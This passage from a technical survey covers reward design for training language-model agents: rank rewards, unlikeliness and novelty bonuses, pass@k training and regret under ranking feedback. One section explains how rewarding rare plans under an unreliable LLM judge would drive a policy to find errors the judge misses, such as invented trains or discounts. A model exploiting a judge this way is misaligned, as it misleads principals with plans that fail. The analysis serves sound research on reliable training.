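where $\tilde p$ is a target success rate and $\tau$ is the highest temperature allowed. With $\tau=1.5$ and a target of 0.5, a task that the policy solves 10% of the time gets a temperature of 1.38, and one that it solves 90% of the time gets 0.72. The policy thus varies its attempts most where it usually fails. This improved both measures in all four comparisons, although pass@128 always stayed below the untrained model's.

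### Early warning signs

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how agents lose variety during training. They trained small Qwen models on Sokoban, FrozenLake, WebShop and a gambling task called Bandit, with 16 rollouts for each starting position. Early in training on Bandit, the agent reasoned about what each option might mean, but later it repeated the same phrases whatever the situation. They call this pattern the Echo Trap.

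The variation in rewards within groups often fell before performance did. In a PPO run on FrozenLake, the standard deviation of the rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Keeping only the half of the prompts with the most varied rewards prevented that collapse.

Entropy was harder to interpret, because a decline alone is not a sign of trouble. Entropy should fall as a policy learns what works, and it fell steadily in a GRPO run that learned FrozenLake well. On Bandit and Sokoban, erratic changes or rapid rises in entropy accompanied the collapse of GRPO runs.

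Rank rewards would hide the most useful of these signals, because a strict ranking gives every group the same spread of rewards. For the same reason, developers couldn't use that spread to filter prompts. Those who train on ranks would need another warning sign, such as how often the judge's choices reverse when the order of the rollouts is swapped.

### Paying less for likely solutions

Ranks can also counteract narrowing. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) rank rollouts by their probability under the policy and give less reward to the more probable correct ones. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only proofs in which every step is valid. Training with ordinary GRPO, using 32 attempts per theorem, clearly improved results when the model had up to 16 attempts, but the trained model did worse than the starting model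 when each had hundreds.

Improving pass@512 requires reinforcing proofs that the policy almost never writes. Suppose that training makes every correct proof 20% more likely, roughly the most that clipping encourages in one update. If the policy proves a theorem half the time, its pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but its pass@512 was already almost 100%. If it proves a theorem once in every 512 attempts, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

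For the first 800 training theorems, He and colleagues sorted each group's proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked which correct ones had become more likely by the end of GRPO training. GRPO had often raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never that of the least likely. The researchers call this rank bias, and also found it in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and no language model.

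The GRPO objective doesn't favour likely solutions, so He and colleagues suspect that the bias towards them comes from the optimiser. Likely solutions are probably also reinforced more because they are sampled more often. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score for each answer and gives a common correct answer 40% of the time, a rare correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 50%. The average gradient for each score is the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the mean reward. The common answer's score therefore rises four times as fast as the rare one's, although both answers earn the same reward. Garg and colleagues add that rewards with several ordered grades can make narrowing worse, because GRPO then reinforces failed attempts that beat their group's average.

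He and colleagues' unlikeliness reward is

$$r_i=R_i\left(1-\beta_{\text{rank}}\,\frac{G-\mathrm{rank}(i)}{G}\right)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta_{\text{rank}}$ is 0.25. Ranks run from 1 for the most probable rollout in the group to $G$ for the least probable. (The paper also calls the most probable one rank 0, which would lower each reward below by 0.03.) In a group of eight with four correct proofs, the rewards might be as follows.

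| Rank by probability | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Correct | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| 8 | Correct | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | Wrong | 0 | −0.99 |

Without the adjustment, each correct proof would have an advantage of 1 and each wrong proof an advantage of −1. The adjustment reinforces the rarest correct proof 1.6 times as much as the most common correct one, and it gives wrong proofs no bonus for being unusual.

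The adjustment makes no difference when only one proof in the group is correct, because standardisation then gives that proof the same advantage whatever its rank. The unlikeliness reward therefore helps the policy keep alternatives it has already found, but doesn't directly help it find a first solution to a hard problem.

He et al. skip groups in which every proof is correct, because rarity alone would determine the update. This doesn't always ensure, as they say it does, that correctness decides whether training reinforces or discourages a proof. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the wrong one is the least probable, the 12 most probable correct proofs get rewards below the group's average, so training discourages them. Clipping the advantages of correct answers, as RLRR does, would prevent this.

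### Results in theorem proving

The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each method proved at least once in 32 attempts. Each run went through the theorems only once, so the policy hadn't trained on a theorem before attempting it. "Passes" is the number of times the algorithm used each batch of proofs to update the policy.

| Method | KL coefficient | Passes | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
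| No training | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 2 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 3 | 8,006 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 1 | 8,023 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 0.10 | 2 | 8,065 |

The best method proved 205 more theorems than ordinary GRPO, but it combined the unlikeliness reward with a stronger KL penalty and a second pass. Comparing the two runs with two passes isolates the effect of the unlikeliness reward, which added 57 theorems, or 0.6% of the total. Extra passes have a similar effect because likely proofs reach the clipping limit first, so later updates act on rarer ones. But each extra pass adds about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes about 190 seconds.

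On 200 theorems held out from training, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved results with many attempts, up to 512, but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. Strengthening the KL penalty alone stopped the decline with many attempts but hardly improved on the starting model. With the unlikeliness reward and two passes, the number of different proofs written per training step fell at first and then recovered, while in the other runs it fell throughout.

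In a larger run, He and colleagues compared their method with DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learned version of the same starting model. On the held-out theorems, their model scored 84.3% with 32 attempts and 88.8% with 128, while DeepSeek's scored 84.8% and 87.5%. As expected, their model led only at 128 attempts, but the lead was just two or three theorems out of 200. On the public miniF2F benchmark, their model was slightly behind at both numbers of attempts.

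### Bonuses for new answers and new representations

Song and colleagues' count-based bonus rewards rarely seen answers, whether or not they are correct. In its plain form, it helped the policy solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test results. This is probably because the policy keeps earning a bonus for repeating a wrong answer, even though one attempt is enough to show that it is wrong. The version that subtracts a constant limits this by penalising answers that recur often. As with the unlikeliness reward, groups in which every answer is correct need an exception, because the penalty would otherwise discourage a correct answer for being common.

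The penalty on repetition within a group preserved the most variety. At the end of training, its pass@32 was 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than ordinary GRPO's in all four combinations of model and data. The count-based bonus gave a higher pass@32 than ordinary GRPO in three of the four. Even with the repetition penalty, pass@32 ended below the best level ordinary GRPO had reached earlier, so the penalty slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it.

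Song and colleagues also prove that the amount of exploration needed can depend on the number of different answers rather than the far larger number of derivations, but only if learning about one derivation also teaches the policy about others that lead to the same answer. This helps only in tasks with few possible answers, and travel planning has too many.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, avoid counting by using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They average the hidden states over a rollout to get a vector $h_i$ and add a bonus to the reward:

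$$r_i=R_i+\beta\,h_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{G}h_jh_j^{\top}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is large when a rollout's vector points in a direction that the rest of the group hardly covers. If seven itineraries have identical vectors and the eighth has a vector at right angles to them, the bonus with a very small $\lambda$ is about $\beta/7$ for each of the seven and $\beta$ for the eighth. The bonus depends only on the current group, so the method encourages batch exploration and doesn't record what the policy tried earlier.

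Tuyls and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three mathematics benchmarks. On AIME, their policy solved as many problems in 80 attempts as GRPO's did in 256. The unlikeliness reward did slightly better than the novelty bonus with fewer than 64 attempts and worse with more, though AIME has only 30 problems. On the other two benchmarks, the novelty bonus roughly matched or beat the unlikeliness reward with two or more attempts. The policy trained with the novelty bonus also produced solutions that were less probable under the original model than GRPO's, which suggests that training did more than reinforce what the model already tended to write.

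Both bonuses can reward wrong answers. This helps when the policy hasn't yet found a right one, but it makes the size of the bonus important. Song and colleagues multiply their bonus by 0.1 or 0.2 and add it after standardisation, so it stays small. Tuyls and colleagues add theirs to the reward before GRPO computes advantages. If every answer in a group is wrong and GRPO standardises as usual, novelty alone determines the advantages, and GRPO pushes the policy towards the most unusual wrong answer as strongly as it would normally push it towards a right one.

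### Why a rarity reward needs a reliable check

The unlikeliness reward works in Lean because an unusual proof that passes the checker is still valid. A language model judge sometimes accepts bad plans, and these are likely to make up a larger share of the unusual plans it accepts than of the usual ones. Suppose that 80% of a travel agent's usual plans work but only 10% of its unusual ones do, and that the judge accepts 95% of working plans and 10% of failing ones. Then about 3% of the usual plans it accepts would fail, compared with about 49% of the unusual ones.

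| Kind of plan | Accepted and works | Accepted but fails | Share of accepted plans that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 76% | 2% | 97% |
| Unusual | 9.5% | 9% | 51% |

A rarity reward would be highest for the unusual plans, nearly half of which fail. A failed plan might include a night train that doesn't exist or an invented discount that brings the trip within budget, and ArenaRL's judge couldn't use outside information to check either. As the policy learned to repeat one such error, the error would become common and lose its extra reward, and a different error that the judge misses would then earn more. Training would in effect search for errors the judge misses, while a count of different strategies would show healthy variety.

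Ranking by a judge creates another problem, because it doesn't give bad plans a reward of zero. Suppose a group of eight plans has evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, and the best plan is the most probable while the second-best is the least probable. The unlikeliness factor reduces the best plan's reward to 0.78 and leaves the second-best at 0.86, so the agent learns to prefer the second-best plan.

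Probability is also a poor measure of how unusual an agent's strategy is. Each additional token usually lowers the probability of the whole text, so long rollouts tend to rank as rare even when they follow a common plan. This matters more for agents that make dozens of tool calls than for proofs, which He and colleagues limited to 512 tokens. Averaging the probability per token would reduce the effect of length, but oddly worded rollouts would still rank as rare. Hidden states may reflect meaning better, but Tuyls and colleagues found that their method, which uses hidden states, didn't help when they selected from text sampled at a high temperature. They suspect that incoherent answers look novel without being correct.

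A developer could limit the risk by giving the extra reward only to plans that pass mechanical checks, such as whether the trains exist, the total stays within budget and the family gets home. The checks would have to catch the failures that matter most to the principal, but they wouldn't need to measure how good a plan is. Even a mathematics checker can miss failures if it looks only at the final answer. When Yue and colleagues read the trained model's solutions to six of the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly, they found a valid derivation for only four.

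## Rewarding the best of several attempts: pass@k training

Bonuses for rare or novel answers require measuring how unusual each answer is. A developer can avoid this by rewarding a group of attempts together, based on the best one. This puts more of the reward on first place and less on the middle of the group.

### From even spacing to winner-takes-all

One way to control the steepness is to reward each rollout with its chance of being the best of $k$, when the other $k-1$ come at random from its group. If a rollout beats $m$ of the other $G-1$, its reward is

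$$r=\binom{m}{k-1}\Big/\binom{G-1}{k-1}$$

With $k=2$ this is the win rate, so the rewards are evenly spaced, while with $k=G$ only the best attempt gets a nonzero reward. The table shows the standardised advantages in a group of eight attempts.

| Place | Best of 2 (even spacing) | Best of 4 | Best of 8 (winner only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.21 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.95 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.11 | −0.38 |
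| 4 | 0.22 | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −0.38 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.74 | −0.38 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.74 | −0.38 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −0.74 | −0.38 |

The points from a single knockout, which give the champion 2.02, lie between even spacing and the best of four.

Steep rewards favour risky strategies. Suppose a steady plan always scores 6, while an ambitious plan scores 10 if every connection works, which happens 30% of the time, and 0 otherwise. In a group with four of each, steady plans win 61% of their comparisons on average and ambitious plans win 39%, so rewards spaced evenly by rank favour steady plans. But there is a 76% chance that at least one ambitious plan succeeds and takes first place. Each ambitious plan therefore has a 19% chance of winning the group, compared with 6% for each steady plan, so rewarding only the winner pushes the policy towards ambitious plans.

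This change lowers the average value from 6 to 3 for a principal who receives one plan. A principal who receives eight ambitious plans and can tell which ones work gets 9.4 on average.

A steep reward doesn't preserve variety by itself. If museum plans always beat park plans, rewarding only the winner makes park plans disappear even faster. A ranking also always has a winner, so one of eight equally good plans would still get 2.65. Pass@k training avoids this problem because it rewards success instead of rank.

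### How pass@k training works

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k as the reward on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The simplest version splits the rollouts for each problem into sets of $k$ and gives every rollout in a set a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. A wrong rollout can therefore receive the same reward as a correct one, so training discourages failed experiments less.

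This version needs many rollouts, so Chen and colleagues also drew overlapping random sets from a smaller number. Their final version averages over all possible sets with a formula, which removes the noise from drawing them:

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-P}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1-P-Q}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{P(1-P)}$$

Here $P$ is the share of all sets of $k$ answers that contain a correct one. Among the sets that include a given wrong answer, $Q$ is the share in which all the other answers are also wrong. For groups of eight and $k=4$, the advantages are as follows.

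| Correct answers in the group | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Pass@4, correct | Pass@4, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0 | 0 |

When at least five of the eight answers are correct, every set of four contains a correct one, so the group has no effect on training. If one plan in eight misses the last train, GRPO penalises that plan heavily, but pass@4 training doesn't penalise it.

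Without the division by $\sigma$, the effect has a simple form. If the policy solves a task with probability $p$, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k=4$, this is 2.9 at $p=0.1$ and 0.004 at $p=0.9$, a ratio of 729 to 1. With many rollouts, dividing by $\sigma$ reduces the ratio to about 15 to 1.

This multiplier is never negative. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that pass@k and pass@1 therefore never conflict on a single task. Raising $p$ improves both, and neither rewards the policy for varying its answers to that task. The incentive for variety comes from tendencies of the policy that affect many tasks at once.

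Suppose strategy A solves 60% of tasks, strategy B solves the other 40%, and the policy can't distinguish the two kinds of task. Always using A gives 60% for both pass@1 and pass@8. Choosing A or B with equal probability on each attempt lowers pass@1 to 50% but raises pass@8 to 99.6%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as this kind of shift between strategies shared across tasks. It proves that once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some task.

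### Graded scores

For tasks with graded scores, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected highest score among $k$ attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) estimates it from $n$ rollouts by sorting the scores and adding them up, with each score weighted by the fraction of size-$k$ subsets in which it is the highest. For $n=8$ and $k=4$, the weights from the highest score down are 0.50, 0.29, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.01, and the three lowest scores have zero weight.

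Training also needs a reward for each rollout. In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis used the amount by which a rollout raises the best score, added up over all the sets $I$ that contain it:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{I\ni i}\Big(\max_{j\in I}g_j-\max_{j\in I\setminus i}g_j\Big)$$

where $g_j$ is the score of rollout $j$. Unlike a winner-only rank reward, this depends on the winning margin. Take seven itineraries with scores from 0.82 to 0.88 in equal steps. With $k=4$, an eighth that scores 0.95 gets four times the reward it would get for scoring 0.89. As with GRPO, a single overrated plan can therefore distort the update.

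With graded scores, a larger $k$ can change which policy is best even for a single task. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a policy that draws a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and can adjust only the mean. The reward is the square of the number up to 1 and zero above 1. With one attempt, the best policy draws a number above 1 about 8% of the time. With eight, it does so more than a third of the time, because one near-perfect attempt makes up for the failures.

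*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) extends the estimator to rollouts from an earlier version of the policy, and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) centres the advantages on zero to make training more stable.

### Results with different values of k

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 16 rollouts per problem. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model solved, averaged over three runs.

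| Trained with | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 37.7 | 42.0 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 61.0 |
| $k=2$ | 36.8 | 46.6 | 52.7 | 59.7 | 65.9 |
| $k=4$ | 36.5 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 69.5 |
| $k=8$ | 35.8 | 44.4 | 55.1 | 65.6 | 71.9 |

Training with the same $k$ as in the test always gave the best result when the test allowed eight or fewer attempts. This also held for Llama and for mathematics. Across the four combinations of model and subject, training with $k=8$ instead of $k=1$ raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points.

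The Llama baselines need some caution. On programming, the model trained with $k=1$ scored 67.4 with one attempt, 67.5 with two and 69.2 with four. An extra independent attempt can't raise the score by more than the previous one did, so these figures can't all come from the same set of samples.

On the easier puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning tasks, training with the larger $k$ also improved single-attempt accuracy. Raising $k$ from 1 to 8 increased pass@1 from 2.0% to 26.7% for Gemma and from 3.3% to 29.7% for Llama. Gemma solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once with $k=1$, compared with 84% with $k=8$. When a policy fails at almost everything, it has little single-attempt accuracy to lose, and the extra weight on rare successes helps it start learning.

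Making rewards as steep as possible worked much less well. An earlier method by Tang and colleagues is equivalent to setting $k$ to the full group size, 16. Its pass@1 on the ARC puzzles was 6.0% with Gemma. On programming, its pass@16 was lower than that of training with $k=8$, even though it optimizes pass@16. With $k=16$ and right-or-wrong rewards, a group gives a training signal only when exactly one attempt succeeds.

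Walder and Karkhanis also found that entropy, a measure of variety, was higher with larger $k$ on mathematics. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles, entropy fell to a low level under ordinary training but stayed higher under pass@k training and rose from step 200. On mazes, wrong answers also became more varied under pass@k training. Randomly rewarding some wrong answers made performance worse, so the benefit of pass@k training doesn't come merely from rewarding wrong answers.

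Chen and colleagues also found that training slowed as $k$ rose from 4 to 16, and attributed this to smaller advantages. With a learning rate four times as high, pass@8 training was faster than pass@4 training at the original rate. Comparisons between values of $k$ therefore partly reflect step size, as the GOPO experiments do.

### Changing k during training

A developer can begin with a large $k$ to explore and reduce it later to make single attempts reliable. Walder and Karkhanis trained with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then switched to $k=1$. The final policy had about the same pass@1 as one trained with $k=1$ throughout and a higher pass@k at every larger $k$ they tested.

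Chen and colleagues tried a similar sequence on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, with two sizes of Qwen model. The figures are percentages.

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Pass@1 only | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k only | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

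The two-stage method more than doubled the smaller model's pass@1 but added only 1.6 points for the larger one. Much of the difference comes from code-breaking puzzles. The smaller model scored 1.2% on these after ordinary training and 96.9% after the two-stage method. The larger model reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone. Exploration seems to have helped most where ordinary training got stuck. The second stage may also have helped simply by adding training steps.

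Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the reward problem by problem. One version ranks problems by the entropy of the policy's answers, then uses pass@1 advantages for the higher-entropy half and pass@k advantages for the rest. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k compared with using either kind of advantage for every problem. Another version uses mostly pass@1 advantages for hard problems and shifts towards pass@k advantages as the success rate rises. Pass@k advantages are close to zero on easy problems, so the policy is no longer trained much on problems it already solves well. Ignoring easy problems altogether only delayed the point where progress stalled.

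### Why single attempts can get worse

Chen and colleagues conclude that pass@k training doesn't harm pass@1, but Barakat and colleagues found that it can. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for pass@8, in five independent runs of 500 steps each. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

They attribute this to prompt interference, in which an update that helps with one problem can hurt with another because a single network solves both. Pass@8 training gives most weight to hard problems, and if improving on those lowers accuracy on easy ones, the average update lowers pass@1. Early in the runs, the pass@8 and pass@1 gradients began to point in opposing directions, and the conflict generally grew as pass@1 fell.

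In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, Barakat and colleagues compared 86 hard problems, which the model solved less than 10% of the time, with 464 easy ones, which it solved more than 85% of the time. Improving on the hard problems tended to worsen average accuracy, and pass@k weighted them heavily enough to outweigh the easy ones. The test left out problems of medium difficulty, which makes the conflict look stronger than it would in ordinary training data.

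Interference also explains why results differ between tasks. The policy solved too few of the ARC puzzles for interference to matter much, whereas Barakat and colleagues' model already solved 70% of its problems on the first attempt.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives less extreme weights by combining pass@k for many values of $k$. *RL2ML* (2026) sets out the identity behind it:

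$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

The left side equals the pass@1 gradient multiplied by $1/p$. That weight is 10 for a task solved 10% of the time and 1.1 for one solved 90% of the time, so easy tasks still contribute to the gradient. In the paper's experiments, this method beat Walder and Karkhanis's at every number of attempts, including 16, the number their method was optimising for. Training directly for a given $k$ may therefore not be the best way to maximise pass@k.

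### Who benefits

Pass@k training suits a user who can run many attempts, check them easily and keep the best, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. Given the Gemma figures, a user who tests 16 programs would choose the policy trained with $k=8$, while one who runs only the first program the model writes would choose $k=1$.

Many principals are in the second position. Barakat and colleagues mention limits on time and cost, and tasks that can't be reliably checked. With agents, some actions also can't be repeated. For example, a family can't take eight day trips and keep the best one. An agent can still draft eight itineraries before booking anything, but the principal gains only if the judge picks the one that works.

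*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and advises against switching between them to make a result look better. For a principal, the relevant $k$ is the number of attempts they can check.

### What contests between people can explain

Economists have long studied how steep prizes should be. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, consider two workers who compete for a high prize $W_1$ and a low prize $W_2$. Each worker's output is skill $\mu$, which costs $C(\mu)$ to acquire, plus luck. In equilibrium,

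$$C'(\mu)=(W_1-W_2)\,g(0)$$

where $g(0)$ is the probability density of a tie in luck. A wider gap between the prizes makes workers invest more, and too wide a gap makes them invest more than the extra output is worth. Lazear and Rosen recommend paying by rank when rank is cheaper to observe than output, which is also why developers rank itineraries.

The model doesn't show that steep prizes encourage risk-taking, because its workers can't choose how variable their output is. Its advice about luck also doesn't apply to language models. In the model, when luck matters more, $g(0)$ falls and the employer has to widen the prize gap to keep workers investing. Rollouts of one policy don't adjust their effort in response to a prize, so a developer who makes rewards steeper because the judge is unreliable would only reinforce lucky winners more strongly.

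*Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* (Rosen, 1985) argues for concentrating prize money at the top so that contestants keep trying in the last rounds. This argument doesn't apply to ArenaRL or Tournament-GRPO either, because every rollout is complete before its first match.

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies a case closer to pass@k, in which a principal needs only one success and nobody knows whether success is possible. If the principal announces successes immediately, it works best to give the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed. But it can work better to keep results secret until the end and share the prize equally among everyone who succeeds.

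Their two-period model shows why. Suppose an invention is feasible with probability 0.5 and, if it is feasible, each of two researchers succeeds with probability 0.5 per attempt. The prize is 100 euros. If both fail once and learn of each other's failure, the chance that the invention is feasible drops to 20%, and a second attempt under winner-takes-all is worth an expected 7.50 euros to each. With secrecy and sharing, a researcher who has failed knows that the other may have succeeded, in which case the invention is feasible and half the prize is still available. A second attempt is then worth about 10.40 euros. If each attempt costs 9 euros, the researchers give up under winner-takes-all but continue under secrecy and sharing.

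Sharing the prize helps only because it keeps people from losing hope. Rollouts in a group are generated without access to one another's results, and they involve no trade-off between effort and a prize. The argument for sharing therefore doesn't apply to training rewards, even though ordinary GRPO resembles equal sharing by giving every correct answer the same reward.

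## What rankings leave out of the principal's utility: regret and distortion

A developer can change how much reward each rank earns, but this can't restore information that the ranking left out. Suppose a travel-planning agent can bring a family home on either of two trains. The early train is always worth 10 to them. The last train gives them an extra hour in town and runs nine times in ten, in which case it is worth 11. Otherwise the family spends the night at the station, which is worth −100. If a judge compares the trips afterwards, the last train wins 90% of the time, but its average value is $0.9\times 11-0.1\times 100=-0.1$.

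In a group of eight with four rollouts of each kind, the last-train plans win 73% of their comparisons on average and the early-train plans win 27%, counting ties as half a win. Evenly spaced rank rewards would therefore make last-train plans more common. The rankings would be the same if a cancellation were worth 9 instead of −100, but the last train would then be the better choice, with an average of 10.8. The early train is better only if the loss from a cancellation is more than nine times the gain from the extra hour, and the rankings don't include that ratio.

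A judge that reads the plans beforehand could weigh the risk and rank the early train first, but it would need to know how often the last train fails to run and how much a night at the station would matter to this family. Even then, ranking the plans for one request doesn't help with trade-offs between requests, such as whether to accept slightly worse restaurants on most trips in exchange for fewer missed trains on a few.

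Whitfill and Slocum prove that this gap is general. No algorithm given only a person's choices between pairs of answers can always find the model that person would most want, because different preferences over models can produce the same choices. The theorem concerns a single principal, the developer, so it does not depend on disagreement between people. Whitfill and Slocum also show that training still trades some examples off against others, with no basis in the data for which ones to sacrifice. In one run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, the average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

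### Regret when the learner sees only rankings

Regret measures the utility that a learner loses by not having used the best fixed option from the start. If $u_t(a)$ is the utility of option $a$ in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the option that the learner chose, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_t)$$

An agent that always books the last train loses 10.1 per trip on average, or 1,010 over 100 trips. Its regret is linear, growing in proportion to time, because it never stops making the same mistake. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Learners that observe numerical utilities can achieve sublinear regret even when the utilities change arbitrarily from round to round.

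Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, ask when a learner can do the same with rankings alone. Utilities lie between −1 and 1, and a temperature $\tau$ sets how noisy the rankings are. Rankings of two options follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utility difference divided by $\tau$. At a temperature of 0.1, an option that is better by 0.1 ranks first 73% of the time. This probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

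The main negative result is that when rankings reflect each round's utility, for any temperature up to 0.1, every algorithm has linear regret on some sequence of utilities. The proof uses two worlds that look the same to the learner. In both, a bus is always worth 0, while a taxi's value varies at random between rounds.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the taxi | −0.50 in 31% of rounds, 0.15 in 69% | −0.02 in 58% of rounds, 0.10 in 42% |
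| How often the taxi ranks first | 57% | 57% |
| Average value of the taxi | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The learner should choose the bus in World 1 and the taxi in World 2. But the taxi ranks first equally often in both, so the learner behaves the same way in both, however long it runs. If it takes the taxi 37.5% of the time, it loses about 0.019 per round on average in either world. Any other share makes the loss larger in one of them.

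People make more mistakes when two options are close, so the noise in their rankings is usually evidence of how large the difference is. Here it is weak evidence, because the logistic curve flattens out as the difference grows. At a temperature of 0.1, a taxi worth −0.25 loses to the bus 92% of the time and one worth −0.50 loses 99% of the time, so doubling the damage hardly changes the rankings.

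Learning becomes possible if the total change in utilities over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than $T$. Liu and colleagues' algorithm counts how often each option beat a fixed comparison option in a window of recent rankings, then inverts the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the utility difference. With a temperature of 0.1, a 73% share of wins gives a difference of about 0.1. A longer window averages out more noise but includes more outdated rankings.

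The algorithm needs some noise, but not too much. Its error bound contains the factor $\tau(e^{1/\tau}+1)^2$, which is about 14 at a temperature of 1 and about 49 million at a temperature of 0.1. With almost no noise, the better option wins every time, whether it is slightly better or much better. With a great deal of noise, the rankings are close to random, and the factor grows again. The bound describes a worst case, so actual errors can be far smaller.

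If the user ranks only the options that the learner tried, the algorithm must also keep exploring. It gives every option a minimum probability, even those that have done badly so far, because otherwise it would have no recent rankings of them.

Rankings of average utility are more informative. A regular customer who remembers all earlier trips might rank the trains by their average utility so far. With 20 trips on each train, the last train still leads only if it has never failed to run. The probability of that is 12%, and it falls to 0.5% after 50 trips. The average also changes slowly. After 1,000 rounds, one more outcome changes it by at most 0.002, so a learner can estimate it from a window of recent rankings even when the utilities themselves change abruptly.

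| The ranking reflects | The user ranks every option | The user ranks only the options tried |
|---|---|---|
| This round's utility | Linear regret in general, sublinear if utilities change slowly | The same |
| Average utility so far | Sublinear with a constant amount of noise, almost linear with nearly none | Linear with little noise, sublinear with a constant amount if utilities change slowly enough |

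Averages don't help with nearly noiseless rankings because these show which option leads but not by how much, so the learner can't see that a lead is about to disappear. When the user ranks only the options tried, an option's average also stays out of date until the learner tries it again. In one of the proofs, a neglected option improves, but a learner that tries it too rarely never sees it move up the ranking.

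Liu and colleagues also simulated a service that chooses between four language models for each prompt. A reward model supplied the utilities, and the average regret fell over time. In other simulations with randomly generated utilities, the algorithm worked even when utilities changed faster than the theorem allows. However, the simulated rankings followed the noise formula that the algorithm assumes, and the plots show results for the best settings found by a search in each experiment.

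### What dueling bandits measure instead

Most earlier research on learning from comparisons studied dueling bandits, where the learner tries to find the best option by picking two in each round and seeing which one wins. These algorithms can achieve sublinear regret from comparisons alone. This is consistent with the impossibility result, mainly because loss is defined differently in the two settings.

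A common definition of regret for dueling bandits is the probability that the best option beats the chosen one, minus one half. By this measure, the last train is the best option because it wins 90% of comparisons. A learner that always picks it has no regret, although the family loses 10.1 per trip. Always picking the early train gives a regret of 0.4 per round, the difference between 90% and 50%.

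Dueling-bandit research also mostly assumes that each option's chance of beating another stays fixed, while Liu and colleagues allow utilities to change arbitrarily. But the learner in the taxi example fails even with fixed probabilities. In each world, the taxi's value comes from an unchanging distribution, and the taxi always has a 57% chance of ranking first. The dueling-bandit learner succeeds because it only has to find the option that wins most often.

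### How far the regret results apply to agents

The impossibility result fits agent training fairly well in one respect, because its proof requires only options whose value varies at random, not an opponent who chooses utilities to mislead the learner. Consecutive training requests come from different users with different needs, so the value of booking the last train can jump from one request to the next. The assumption that utilities change slowly suits a service that learns one customer's tastes better than it suits a batch of unrelated requests.

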